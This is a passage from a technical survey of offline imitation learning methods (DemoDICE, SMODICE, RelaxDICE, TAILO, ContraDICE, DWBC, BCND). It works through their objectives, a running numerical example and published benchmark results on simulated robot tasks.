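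The PU technique mattered least. TAILO with ORIL's simpler PU loss came close to the full method on most tasks, but it failed when the demonstrations came from a HalfCheetah with a shorter body than the learner's. Every expert state in that task looks different from the unlabelled ones, so the classifier can easily separate the two sets by their source. Without any PU learning, TAILO also failed on that task and on a Hopper task whose expert set contained only the first and last 50 steps of a run.

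## DemoDICE and SMODICE: staying close to the unlabelled data

Yan and colleagues' ablation of ORIL suggests that how a method turns scores into a policy can matter more than the scores themselves. DemoDICE and SMODICE change that step. Like ORIL, they train a discriminator on the expert set and the unlabelled set, but they also penalise the learner for moving away from the unlabelled set, and they finish by cloning that set with a weight on each recording. The penalty protects the learner where data is sparse, but it also pulls the learner towards any bad behaviour in the unlabelled set.

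### A penalty for leaving the data

Expert demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the states and actions that a learner may meet. Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, blame this narrow coverage for the instability of offline methods that use expert data alone. Their objective adds a second divergence to the one that ValueDICE minimises:

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_U).$$

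Here $d_U$ is the occupancy of all the recordings, including the small expert set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second divergence is infinite if the learner ever does something that never occurs in the recordings, and large if it often does something that is rare in them. Since occupancy counts states as well as actions, the penalty also discourages the learner from entering unfamiliar states.

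The argument for such a regulariser is that a learner with only a fixed dataset can't try an unrecorded action to correct a wrong estimate of its value, so avoiding the action is safer. This works even with poor demonstrations, which still record how the environment responds to clumsy actions and may show how to recover from them.

### From two divergences to weighted cloning

The objective is not convex in the policy, so an optimiser could get stuck in a poor solution. It is convex in the occupancy, because both divergences are convex and the flow conditions that define a valid occupancy are linear. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, which extends DemoDICE to transfer skills between different robots, set out the derivation. It starts from a rearrangement:

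$$D_{\text{KL}}(d\|d_E)+\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(d\|d_U)=(1+\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}(d\|d_U)-\mathbb{E}_d[r],\qquad r=\log\frac{d_E}{d_U}.$$

Minimising this is reinforcement learning with the log density ratio as the reward, plus a penalty for leaving the data. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Train a discriminator $c$ with expert pairs as positives and the pooled recordings as negatives, and set $r=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$.
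2. Attach a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to each state's flow condition. For any fixed $\nu$ the best occupancy has a closed form, which leaves a single convex problem in $\nu$:

$$\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\nu(s_0)]+(1+\alpha)\log\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\!\left[\exp\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\alpha}\right],\quad A_\nu=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

3. Clone the pooled recordings, giving each pair the weight $w=\exp\big(A_\nu/(1+\alpha)\big)$.

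The multiplier acts as a value function and $A_\nu$ as an advantage, so a recording gets a large weight if it looks expert-like or leads to states that do. The policy does not appear until step 3, so DemoDICE solves for the value function once instead of having to update it and a policy against each other, as ValueDICE does. DemoDICE still has both of ValueDICE's biases, because step 2 contains the logarithm of an average and an average over next states.

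False negatives also have two effects in this design, and they cancel. Expert recordings hidden in the log count as negatives when the discriminator is trained, as in the simplest version of ORIL, which lowers the density ratio for expert behaviour. But they also add copies of that behaviour for step 3 to clone. In the running example with $\alpha=0$, A has a weight of $0.90/0.41=2.2$ and makes up 41% of the log, so its weighted share is again 0.90. With an exact discriminator, DemoDICE therefore doesn't require an estimate of the expert fraction.

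### How far the penalty moves the target

Without dynamics, the best occupancy is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

$$d^*\;\propto\; d_E^{\,1/(1+\alpha)}\;d_U^{\,\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ both have equal influence. In the running example, A gets $\sqrt{0.90\times0.41}=0.607$ and B gets $\sqrt{0.10\times0.59}=0.243$. Rescaled to sum to one, these give A a share of 0.71, down from the expert's 0.90. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\alpha$, and for a worse log in which only 5% of the recordings come from the expert and A's share is 0.235. (The expert set is small enough to ignore when pooling.)

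| α | Share of A, log 30% expert | Share of A, log 5% expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

This is a mild form of the contaminated target, built into the objective. The user can reduce it by lowering $\alpha$. Kim and colleagues suggest 0.05, and the loss at that setting is one or two percentage points here.

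Weighted cloning would copy only recorded actions even at $\alpha=0$, but a positive $\alpha$ is still useful because it makes the weights less extreme. At $\alpha=0$, each recording of A counts 13 times as much as one of B, and at $\alpha=1$ only 3.6 times as much. Less extreme weights spread the policy's training over more recordings and reduce the effect of errors in the scores. The running example assumes unlimited data and exact scores, so it shows the penalty's drawback but not this benefit.

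### SMODICE: matching states without expert actions

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, wanted a method that could learn from videos, or from an expert with a different body, where the expert's actions are missing or useless. Their method, SMODICE, scores states only:

$$\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\!\left[\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_U(s)}\right]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(d(s,a)\,\|\,d_U(s,a)\big).$$

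A discriminator between expert states and logged states supplies the log ratio, and the rest proceeds as in DemoDICE. The penalty can be split into a part for states and a part for actions. The state part combines with the score to give the divergence from the expert's states, so the objective amounts to minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(d(s)\,\|\,d_E(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_U(\cdot|s)\big),$$

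where $\pi_U$ is the log's average policy. SMODICE tries to visit the expert's states while choosing actions as close to the log's as it can.

SMODICE has no $\alpha$ to reduce, so the strength of the pull toward the unlabelled data depends on the task. Suppose A and B in the running example lead to different states, each lasting one step. Ignoring discounting, the two terms then have equal weight, and SMODICE picks A 71% of the time, the same as DemoDICE at $\alpha=1$. If the states last ten steps, the state term counts ten times as much and the share rises to 88%. If A and B lead to the same state, the expert's states give no information about the choice, and SMODICE picks A 41% of the time, as in the log.

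Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE with a single expert trajectory. For the four simulated bodies, the unlabelled data was a log of about a million random steps with at most 200 expert trajectories mixed in. SMODICE reached or came close to expert performance on all four, matching DemoDICE, which was also given the expert's actions. On a kitchen task, where a robot arm has to move several objects in turn, DemoDICE's performance collapsed early in training. Ma and colleagues think this happened because DemoDICE uses the KL divergence, whose exponentials can be numerically unstable.

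SMODICE can replace KL in the penalty with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which gives each recording the weight $\max(0,\,1+A)$ instead of an exponential. This choice affects the results a lot. Ma and colleagues used $\chi^2$ on most tasks but found KL better on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Yan and colleagues point out that the implementation uses half the $\chi^2$ divergence, while the theory requires a penalty at least as large as KL. For two-outcome distributions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.9, KL is 0.071 and $\chi^2$ is 0.090, but half of $\chi^2$ is only 0.045. Using the full value considerably improved performance on Walker2d but made little difference elsewhere, so the error explains only part of the weakness.

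The best evidence for the regulariser comes from tests with mismatched experts, such as an Ant with shortened front legs. Ma and colleagues gave SMODICE and ORIL the same discriminator, and SMODICE lost much less performance when the expert's body changed. They attribute this to the occupancy penalty. However, they ran ORIL with TD3-BC, a reinforcement learning algorithm with its own cloning penalty, so the comparison is between two ways of staying near the data. The two methods also learn values differently.

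### Coverage, and errors in the discriminator

The log density ratio is finite only if the log contains whatever the expert does. This is the coverage condition. DemoDICE needs it for state-action pairs, and SMODICE for states:

$$d_U(s)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad d_E(s)>0.$$

DemoDICE adds the expert set to the log, which barely satisfies the condition for each pair in the expert's recordings. If the expert set is a single trajectory of 1,000 steps in a pool of a million, most of the expert's behaviour remains almost uncovered.

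Having few examples of a behaviour in the log causes problems well before the ratio becomes infinite. If A made up 1% of the log, its ratio would be 90, and in a log of 1,000 recordings, 10 would carry 90% of the total weight. The policy would depend on the details of those ten. If A never occurred in the log, the policy could not learn it, however the recordings were weighted.

Ma and colleagues regard the coverage condition as a technical assumption required for their proofs but not their experiments. They are partly right, because a neural network outputs a finite ratio even where the true ratio is infinite, so the algorithm keeps running. In their test with a HalfCheetah expert whose torso was half the normal length, the learner could not reach the expert's states at all, yet SMODICE was the only method tested that made any progress. Yan and colleagues later did clearly better on the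 same problem with TAILO. Where coverage fails, the score depends on how the network generalises to states it was not trained on, and it may not do so sensibly.

Discriminator errors affect the policy through the exponential. If the discriminator outputs 0.30 for B instead of the correct 0.14, B's density ratio becomes 2.5 times too large. With $\alpha=0$, the policy then picks A 78% of the time instead of 90%. In longer tasks, $\nu$ also propagates an overrated state's score to earlier states, so recordings that lead to that state gain weight too.

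The worst error is memorisation, where the discriminator gives every unlabelled recording the same low score. The weights are then nearly uniform, and the method becomes plain cloning of the log, which is 41% A. DemoDICE and SMODICE are in theory immune to false negatives, but they are as vulnerable to memorisation as ORIL. A common defence is a Lipschitz regulariser, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. Yan and colleagues found it crucial for getting useful scores on the log.

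### RelaxDICE: a limit instead of a match

DemoDICE's penalty is smallest when the learner reproduces the unlabelled data exactly, which is undesirable when most of that data is suboptimal. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) object in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* that even the optimal policy incurs this penalty. Lowering the penalty's weight, $\alpha$, reduces the bias but leaves the learner freer to take actions the data doesn't support. Their method, RelaxDICE, penalises only behaviour that is much more common in the learner than in the data.

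The divergences in this section average a convex function $f(u)$ of the ratio $u=d/d_U$. RelaxDICE replaces the part of $f$ below a threshold $\beta$ with a straight line:

$$\tilde f_\beta(u)=\begin{cases}f'(\beta)\,(u-1) & u<\beta\\ f(u)+C & u\ge\beta,\end{cases}$$

where $C$ makes the two pieces meet. The straight part averages to zero because both distributions sum to one, so the total penalty is zero whenever no ratio exceeds $\beta$. In the running example, the expert's ratios are 2.2 for A and 0.17 for B. With $\beta=2.2$ the expert's policy costs nothing, and the optimum stays at 90% however large $\alpha$ is. If $\beta$ were 1.5, the learner would start paying once it picked A more than 61.5% of the time.

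The true bound is unknown, so the algorithm sets $\beta$ to a running average of the largest density ratio that the discriminator estimates in each training batch. A second version, RelaxDICE-DRC, compares the learner with a reweighted version of the unlabelled data, which should already be closer to the expert. Its $\beta$ and $\alpha$ need tuning for each task, which is hard to do without running the policy.

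Yu and colleagues tested the methods with one expert trajectory and logs that mixed expert and random transitions in four ratios. The table shows the methods' normalised returns, averaged over Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant.

| Expert-to-random ratio in the log | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC | BC on the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 76.6 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.15 | 53.8 | 64.6 | 65.5 | 15.0 |
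| 0.10 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 48.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 7.9 |

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of 22 settings, which included two tasks with a simulated hand. The relaxed penalty seems to help, but the penalty does not seem to have been the main difficulty, because RelaxDICE's own score fell by more than 60% between the best and worst logs, and at DemoDICE's setting of $\alpha=0.05$ the pull towards the log should be small. Most of the decline probably comes from expert behaviour being scarcer and the discriminator having to find it. The gap in the last row also depends heavily on Ant, where DemoDICE scored −5.3 with a very wide margin of error. On the other three bodies, DemoDICE averaged 28.4 and RelaxDICE 26.1.

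Varying $\alpha$ supports the argument about the penalty more directly. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Yu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 for all four logs. DemoDICE's scores fell sharply, as expected from the geometric mean, while RelaxDICE's hardly changed. That robustness is useful to someone with only a fixed log, who can't try several settings and keep the best.

Their comparison also includes a baseline that clones the log using the raw density ratios as weights, with no value function. It averaged 16.6 on the best log, slightly worse than unweighted cloning. In this test, at least, the ratios were of little use unless a method also accounted for where each action led.

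### TAILO: what happens when recordings have gaps

Real logs have missing data because sensors drop out and people delete faulty or private segments. Yan and colleagues show that missing transitions can make the value function in these methods diverge. With $\alpha=0$, each transition from $s$ to $s'$ adds a term $\exp(r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s))$ to the loss. In three consecutive transitions, $s_1\to s_2$, $s_2\to s_3$ and $s_3\to s_4$, $\nu(s_2)$ therefore appears twice, with a plus sign in the first transition's term and a minus sign in the second's, and these opposing effects keep it from diverging.

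Without the middle transition, the value of $s_2$ appears only with a plus sign and the value of $s_3$ only with a minus sign, so training can always reduce the loss by lowering the first or raising the second. Neither value has a limit, and as they diverge, the weights of the two remaining transitions shrink towards zero, even if both are expert behaviour.

In a problem with few states, other recordings would pass through the same states and supply the missing terms. With continuous states, almost no state occurs twice, so the method can rely only on the network's tendency to give similar states similar values. Joining $s_1$ directly to $s_3$ closes the gap but teaches false dynamics. Treating $s_2$ as the end of the run may teach the learner to stop there, and a model that guesses the missing action can't fill a gap of several steps.

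Yan and colleagues tested this by deleting one state-action pair in every 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 from a log of 200 expert trajectories and a million random steps. SMODICE often collapsed as its values diverged, and so did LobsDICE, a related method that matches pairs of consecutive states. Deleting more data did not always do more damage. On Walker2d, SMODICE collapsed with one pair in five missing but not with one in three missing, presumably because the network's smoothing failed in the first case and worked in the second. The same analysis applies to DemoDICE's loss, although these tests did not include DemoDICE.

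Their own method, TAILO, avoids the problem by using a discounted sum of the scores that follow each action in its recording instead of a value function. With $\gamma=0.998$, a state 100 steps later still counts 82% as much as the current one. A missing step removes only one of hundreds of terms, and the sum cannot diverge. If a recording ends early, TAILO repeats the score of its last known state.

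TAILO's performance stayed largely stable at every level of deletion. When the expert set contained only about 100 of the expert trajectory's 1,000 steps, taken from its beginning and end in various proportions, TAILO often did about as well as with the complete trajectory, while SMODICE and LobsDICE were unstable.

TAILO gives up the value function, which can credit a good action even if its trajectory later went wrong, provided other trajectories show a good way to continue from the same state. TAILO credits an action only with what followed it in its own trajectory, so it undervalues good actions in trajectories that ended badly and overvalues mistakes in trajectories that recovered. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore needs data containing whole expert trajectories, or at least long expert-like segments. Their benchmarks meet this condition because they combine complete expert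 trajectories with random data. A dataset in which every trajectory mixes good and bad decisions would be a harder test.

### ContraDICE: learning from labelled mistakes

So far the only labelled data has been good. Someone who can recognise expert driving can often recognise dangerous driving too, and Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a small set of demonstrations marked as undesirable. Their method, ContraDICE, moves the learner towards the good set, with occupancy $d_G$, and away from the bad set, with occupancy $d_B$:

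$$\min_d\; D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G)-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_B).$$

Subtracting a convex function usually destroys convexity. Here the same rearrangement as for DemoDICE gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U)-\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{d_G}{d_U}-\alpha\log\frac{d_B}{d_U}\right],$$

which is convex as long as $\alpha\le1$. Two discriminators estimate the two ratios, one for the good set and one for the bad, each against the pooled data.

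In the running example, with the poor policy's recordings as the bad set, $\alpha=0.1$ raises the share of A to 93% and $\alpha=0.5$ raises it to 99.7%. The learner does better than the expert because it avoids the expert's mistakes, which resemble the poor policy's behaviour. But the factor on the penalty is $1-\alpha$, rather than DemoDICE's $1+\alpha$, so increasing $\alpha$ to push the learner further from the bad data also weakens the penalty that keeps it close to the log. It also amplifies errors in the scores, because ContraDICE divides them by $1-\alpha$ instead of $1+\alpha$, which doubles them at $\alpha=0.5$. Partly for stability, the practical algorithm replaces the exponential in the loss with a linear lower bound.

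Hoang and colleagues built 18 test sets from simulated bodies, a robot hand and the kitchen task. For the simulated bodies, each set had one good trajectory, ten bad ones, and a log that mixed random or medium data with 30 expert trajectories. ContraDICE averaged a normalised return of 94.1, compared with 78.8 when it was trained without the bad set and 21.2 for SMODICE. SMODICE failed almost completely on the hand and kitchen tasks. The labelled bad trajectories added about 15 points, and most of ContraDICE's lead over SMODICE came from other parts of the method.

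The bad set helped most where the log contained a competent but mediocre alternative to expert behaviour. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the version without the bad set scored 48.6, not far above the 42.5 from cloning the whole log, so it had probably learned mostly the medium gait. Adding ten trajectories of that gait, labelled as undesirable, raised the score to 77.6. In a further test, a single bad trajectory was enough for good performance.

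These conditions favour ContraDICE because the labelled bad trajectories came from the same dataset as most of the log, so they were a sample of exactly the behaviour to avoid. A few examples would represent the bad behaviour less well in a log with many kinds of failure. Hoang and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct, and a good run mislabelled as undesirable would push the learner away from expert behaviour.

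## DWBC: cloning weighted by a discriminator

DemoDICE and SMODICE finish by cloning the log with weights, but they compute those weights from a value function that can diverge. Discriminator-Weighted Behavioral Cloning (DWBC), the method of Xu and colleagues, needs no value function. A discriminator scores each recording, a short formula turns the score into a weight, and the policy learns by weighted cloning. Training alternates between two supervised learning problems, with no learned reward and no inner round of reinforcement learning.

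### The policy as an input to the discriminator

DWBC trains its discriminator $d$ with the same positive-unlabelled (PU) loss as ORIL, without Kiryo and colleagues' floor, but gives it $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as an input alongside the state and action. This extra input is the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action.

Xu and colleagues justify this with an example in which the expert set holds only the final parts of expert runs, while the unlabelled set holds bad runs and the early parts of those expert runs. The unlabelled states look much like one another and quite unlike the expert set, so a classifier that sees only states and actions has little information for separating the expert data from the bad data. A policy that has begun to learn the task should give expert actions a higher probability than bad ones, and that difference can help the classifier.

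The extra input, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, adds no new information, because for a given policy it is determined by the state and the action. With unlimited data, the discriminator's scores would be the same without it. It can only help a network generalise from limited data, and it could also do harm, since a policy that has cloned a bad demonstration gives the bad actions a high probability too.

In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues tested DWBC without the input. Removing it lowered the return on 18 of 20 datasets from simulated bodies. On one Ant dataset the return fell from 3,417 to 2,310, but on HalfCheetah it hardly changed. They found that the input mattered more when the unlabelled set contained more expert data. Hopper with random data was an exception, as the input added 700 points with three hidden expert trajectories but only 6 points with six.

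### Where the two weight formulas come from

The weight of a recording depends on which set it belongs to:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\alpha-\dfrac{\eta}{d(1-d)} & \text{in the expert set}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1-d} & \text{in the unlabelled set.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the assumed expert fraction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of ordinary cloning on the expert set. Xu and colleagues use $\eta=0.5$ and $\alpha=7.5$ on every dataset, and clip $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9 so neither formula goes to infinity.

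They derive the formulas from an adversarial argument. Because the policy's log-probability is an input to the discriminator, changing the policy changes the discriminator's loss. Xu and colleagues want the policy to make that loss as large as possible, on the theory that a classifier trained against the worst case becomes more robust. By the chain rule, each recording's effect on the loss is a product of three factors:

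$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial\log\pi}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. An unlabelled recording contributes $-\log(1-d)$ to the loss, and the derivative of this is $1/(1-d)$, the weight in the formula. An expert recording contributes $-\eta\log d+\eta\log(1-d)$, whose derivative is $-\eta/(d(1-d))$. The minus sign means that the worst-case policy would make the expert's actions less likely, so the $\alpha$ term has to outweigh it. The last factor is the usual gradient for cloning.

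The middle factor measures how strongly the discriminator's output depends on the policy input. Its value is unknown, so Xu and colleagues drop it and call the result a relaxed condition. If the output did not depend on the policy input, the middle factor would be zero and changing the policy could not change the loss, yet DWBC's weights would stay the same. The derivation therefore motivates the weights but does not prove that they lead to the expert's policy. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) criticises this whole family of methods on similar grounds, and ISW-BC, a later method, uses different weights for which such a proof exists.

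With the paper's settings, the weights are as follows:

| Discriminator output | Weight in the unlabelled set | Weight in the expert set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 5.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 5.12 |
| 0.9 or more | 10.00 | 1.94 |

No unlabelled recording gets a weight near zero, because $1/(1-d)$ is at least 1 even without clipping, and clipping raises the minimum to 1.11. Clipping also limits the weight to 10, so the best recording in the log counts at most nine times as much as the worst.

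The expert-set weights are lowest when the discriminator is most confident, whether it is right or wrong, and they stay positive only because $\alpha$ is large. The paper allows any $\alpha$ of at least 1, but with $\eta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$ every expert-set weight would be negative, and the policy would learn to avoid the expert's recorded actions.

### The running example

With exact PU scores, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.05, which clipping raises to 0.1. The unlabelled weights are then 2.93 for A and 1.11 for B. As A makes up 41% of the unlabelled set, its weighted share is

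$$\frac{0.41\times2.93}{0.41\times2.93+0.59\times1.11}=0.65.$$

The expert's share is 0.90. Using the PU score itself as the weight would have recovered it, since $0.41\times0.66=0.27$ and $0.59\times0.05=0.03$. DWBC's weight measures how sensitive the discriminator's loss is to a recording, not the probability that the recording came from the expert.

The 0.65 leaves out the expert-set term and the policy input. The policy input would change nothing here, because the scores are already exact. The expert-set term changes a lot:

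| Assumed expert fraction | Share of A, unlabelled term only | Share of A, both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 (the paper's setting) | 0.86 | 0.87 |

In the lower row, the PU loss again has no minimum for A, so A's score rises to the clipping limit and A gets the full weight of 10. The wrong fraction therefore separates the two actions better than the right one. This is a lucky result of combining two approximations, but it suggests why a fixed setting of 0.5 might work on logs with far less expert data.

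The limited range of weights matters more when expert behaviour is very rare in the unlabelled data. If it makes up 0.3% of the data and the discriminator recognises all of it, the weights raise its share of the unlabelled term to only 2.6%. The policy then has to learn mainly from the expert set, or from states that the bad runs never reach.

### BCND and the need for a good majority

BCND, one of the baselines Xu and colleagues chose, also clones with weights but uses neither an expert set nor a discriminator. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) introduced it for a single pool of recordings. BCND clones the pool in five rounds. After the first round, it weights each recording by the probability that the previous round's policy gave to the recorded action. It averages five networks in each round to steady the weights.

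Each round increases the share of whichever action is already more common. In the running example, the first round gives odds of 41 to 59 for A against B, and each later round multiplies them by $0.41/0.59=0.69$. After five rounds, the policy picks A 14% of the time. If the expert had supplied 80% of the log, A would have made up 76% of it, and after five rounds the policy would pick A more than 99% of the time.

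Xu and colleagues say that BCND needs more than half of the log to be expert data. Sasaki and Yamashina give a slightly different condition, which is that in each state the main peak of the recorded actions must be closer to the expert's behaviour than to the bad behaviour. In the running example, an expert fraction of 43% would be enough, because the poor policy also picks A sometimes. In one of Sasaki and Yamashina's tests, about half of all actions were drawn uniformly at random from the possible range, so they formed no peak. BCND still matched the expert on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. It did worse when the bad behaviour was always the same action, which forms a sharp peak.

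### Three ways of hiding expert data

Xu and colleagues compared DWBC with cloning, BCND, ORIL and DemoDICE on 36 datasets, twelve for each of three ways of splitting the data.

For each of four simulated bodies, the datasets draw on ten expert trajectories and 1,000 random ones. The number in a dataset's name is the percentage of expert trajectories moved into the unlabelled set with the random ones. At 30, three are moved and seven stay in the expert set. At 60, four stay, and at 90, only one does. A Hopper body controlled at random falls after about 22 steps, while an expert run lasts 1,000, so the expert trajectories make up 12%, 22% and 29% of the unlabelled steps. On HalfCheetah, where random runs don't end early, they make up 0.3%, 0.6% and 0.9%.

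The experiments also used mixed-skill logs from the same bodies. The top 5% of trajectories by true return counted as good. Every second, fifth or tenth good trajectory went into the expert set, and all other trajectories went into the unlabelled set. The expert trajectories are only the best runs in a mediocre log, so even perfect imitation of them may not score 100.

The last twelve datasets came from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated human-like hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Xu and colleagues split 100 expert trajectories in the same proportions of 30, 60 and 90 percent, and added 1,000 trajectories from weak cloned policies because D4RL has no random data for these tasks.

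As the number rises from 30 to 90, the unlabelled set contains more expert behaviour and the expert set shrinks. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out this shrinkage for a similar split. A lower score at 90 could therefore come from more false negatives, fewer known positives, or both. In the first and third groups, however, the total amount of expert data is constant, so a method that found every hidden expert trajectory should score about the same at 30, 60 and 90.

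### What the comparison found

The following table averages the published normalised returns over the twelve datasets in each group.

| Unlabelled data | BC, expert set | BC, all data | BCND | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and expert | 48.4 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 69.4 |
| Graded | 46.1 | 42.9 | 8.5 | 57.6 | 8.6 | 56.9 |
| Hand tasks | 43.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 52.8 |

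DWBC has a clear lead in two of the groups and is level with ORIL in the other. Xu and colleagues count it as best on 27 of the 36 datasets, although the scores they print give 26, including a tie with DemoDICE. It was best on 21 of the 24 datasets with random or cloned data but on fewer than half of the graded ones. Some individual results show more than the averages:

| Dataset | BC, expert set | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC |
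|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random, 30 | 74.8 | 70.7 | 42.4 | 87.2 |
| Hopper, random, 60 | 75.9 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 87.4 |
| Hopper, random, 90 | 24.2 | 59.5 | 38.4 | 86.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random, 30 | 24.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| HalfCheetah, random, 90 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Pen, cloned, 30 | 99.5 | 43.0 | 65.5 | 100.9 |
| Pen, cloned, 90 | 40.5 | 2.9 | 32.4 | 93.4 |
| Walker2d, graded, every 2nd | 53.2 | 65.3 | 0.2 | 59.8 |
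| Walker2d, graded, every 5th | 48.9 | 61.3 | 0.2 | 50.7 |
| Walker2d, graded, every 10th | 25.9 | 56.4 | 0.2 | 49.5 |

The Hopper rows are the best evidence that DWBC finds expert behaviour hidden in the unlabelled data. DWBC's score stays at about 87 as the expert set shrinks from seven trajectories to one, while cloning that one trajectory scores only 24.2. On the pen task, DWBC barely improves on cloning with 70 known expert trajectories, but more than doubles its score with ten.

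On HalfCheetah, DWBC's score falls from 43.9 to 3.4 even though the expert share of the unlabelled data triples, so the smaller set of labelled expert data is the more likely cause. With only one trajectory labelled as expert, the discriminator has to identify 9,000 expert steps among a million. The score on Ant falls similarly, from 91.3 to 25.7.

Each score averages five training runs, and the spread between runs is often wide. On Hopper with every tenth good trajectory in the expert set, DWBC scored 61.0 (standard deviation 5.8) and ORIL scored 59.1 (standard deviation 4.2), so DWBC's lead is too small to mean much. The cloning baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Xu and colleagues list weight decay for DWBC's policy but not for the baselines, and Li and colleagues found in their tests of ValueDICE that a little weight decay greatly improved cloning from a single trajectory.

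### Why ORIL and DemoDICE did badly

Xu and colleagues conclude from ORIL's low scores on random data that offline reinforcement learning cannot learn well from low-quality datasets. In their earlier draft, they blamed the learned reward for not separating expert from other behaviour. The later explanation fits better because DWBC's discriminator uses a PU loss on the same data and works well enough for cloning. Yan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did more damage than the classifier.

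Neither explanation accounts for ORIL's three Hopper scores of 70.7, 8.0 and 59.5. If low-quality data were the problem, the scores should rise as more expert trajectories enter the log, and if the small expert set were the problem, they should fall. A collapse in the middle looks more like unstable training. Xu and colleagues saw ORIL's performance decline during training on some tasks, and they report the average of the last ten evaluations, so earlier, higher scores don't offset a late decline. They also wrote their own version of ORIL because they found no public code. These scores are therefore weak evidence about false negatives, and they don't show how well Żołna and colleagues' original version would have done.

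ORIL's better results on graded logs make sense if mediocre behaviour is useful. A value function can credit a competent run that looks nothing like the expert set, provided it leads to good states. DWBC gives such a run a low weight because it only measures resemblance to the expert. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that expert-based weights in general waste good data outside the expert's distribution, whereas weights based on an action's advantage would use it. Two HalfCheetah results support this objection, since cloning all the data beat DWBC's selective cloning. The scores were 36.8 and 29.0 with two good trajectories in the expert set, and 33.0 and 27.8 with one.

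Xu and colleagues' explanation for DemoDICE's failure is less convincing. They think its penalty holds the policy too close to a log full of bad data. But a policy that copied the graded Walker2d log would score between 33 and 46, as cloning all the data did, and DemoDICE scored 0.2. Too strong a penalty would lower the score to the log's level, not to that of random behaviour. A numerical failure seems more likely, perhaps of the kind Ma and colleagues suspected when DemoDICE collapsed on their kitchen task. DemoDICE had also done well in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

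### Run time and choosing a policy offline

DWBC trains quickly. For 500,000 steps on the same type of graphics processor, plain cloning took 52 minutes, DWBC 1 hour 44 minutes, DemoDICE 3 hours 40 minutes, BCND 7 hours 52 minutes and ORIL 8 hours 40 minutes. DWBC took a fifth as long as ORIL and twice as long as plain cloning, although Xu and colleagues describe its time as only slightly more than cloning's.

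Because the trained discriminator takes policy information as input, it can also help choose between candidate policies without running them. Xu and colleagues gave it the expert recordings and each candidate's log-probabilities, then ranked the candidates by the discriminator's average output. They tested nine policies on each of Hopper, Walker2d and the pen task, and the ranking put almost every pair in the order of their true returns. They did not compare this with the simpler method of ranking policies by the probability each gives to the expert's actions. Both methods could overrate a policy that has memorised the expert set.

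### When the expert set is very small

As Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier draft, DWBC inherits cloning's inability to recover once the policy drifts outside the log.

Zhang and colleagues, including two of DWBC's inventors, try to widen the coverage with D2MIL, which generates extra recordings using a learned model of the environment's dynamics. One discriminator estimates whether the generated movements are realistic, and another, with DWBC's PU loss and policy input, scores their quality. D2MIL beat DWBC on every task in tests using 1% of D4RL's expert trajectories, split between the two sets, plus 2% of the medium data.

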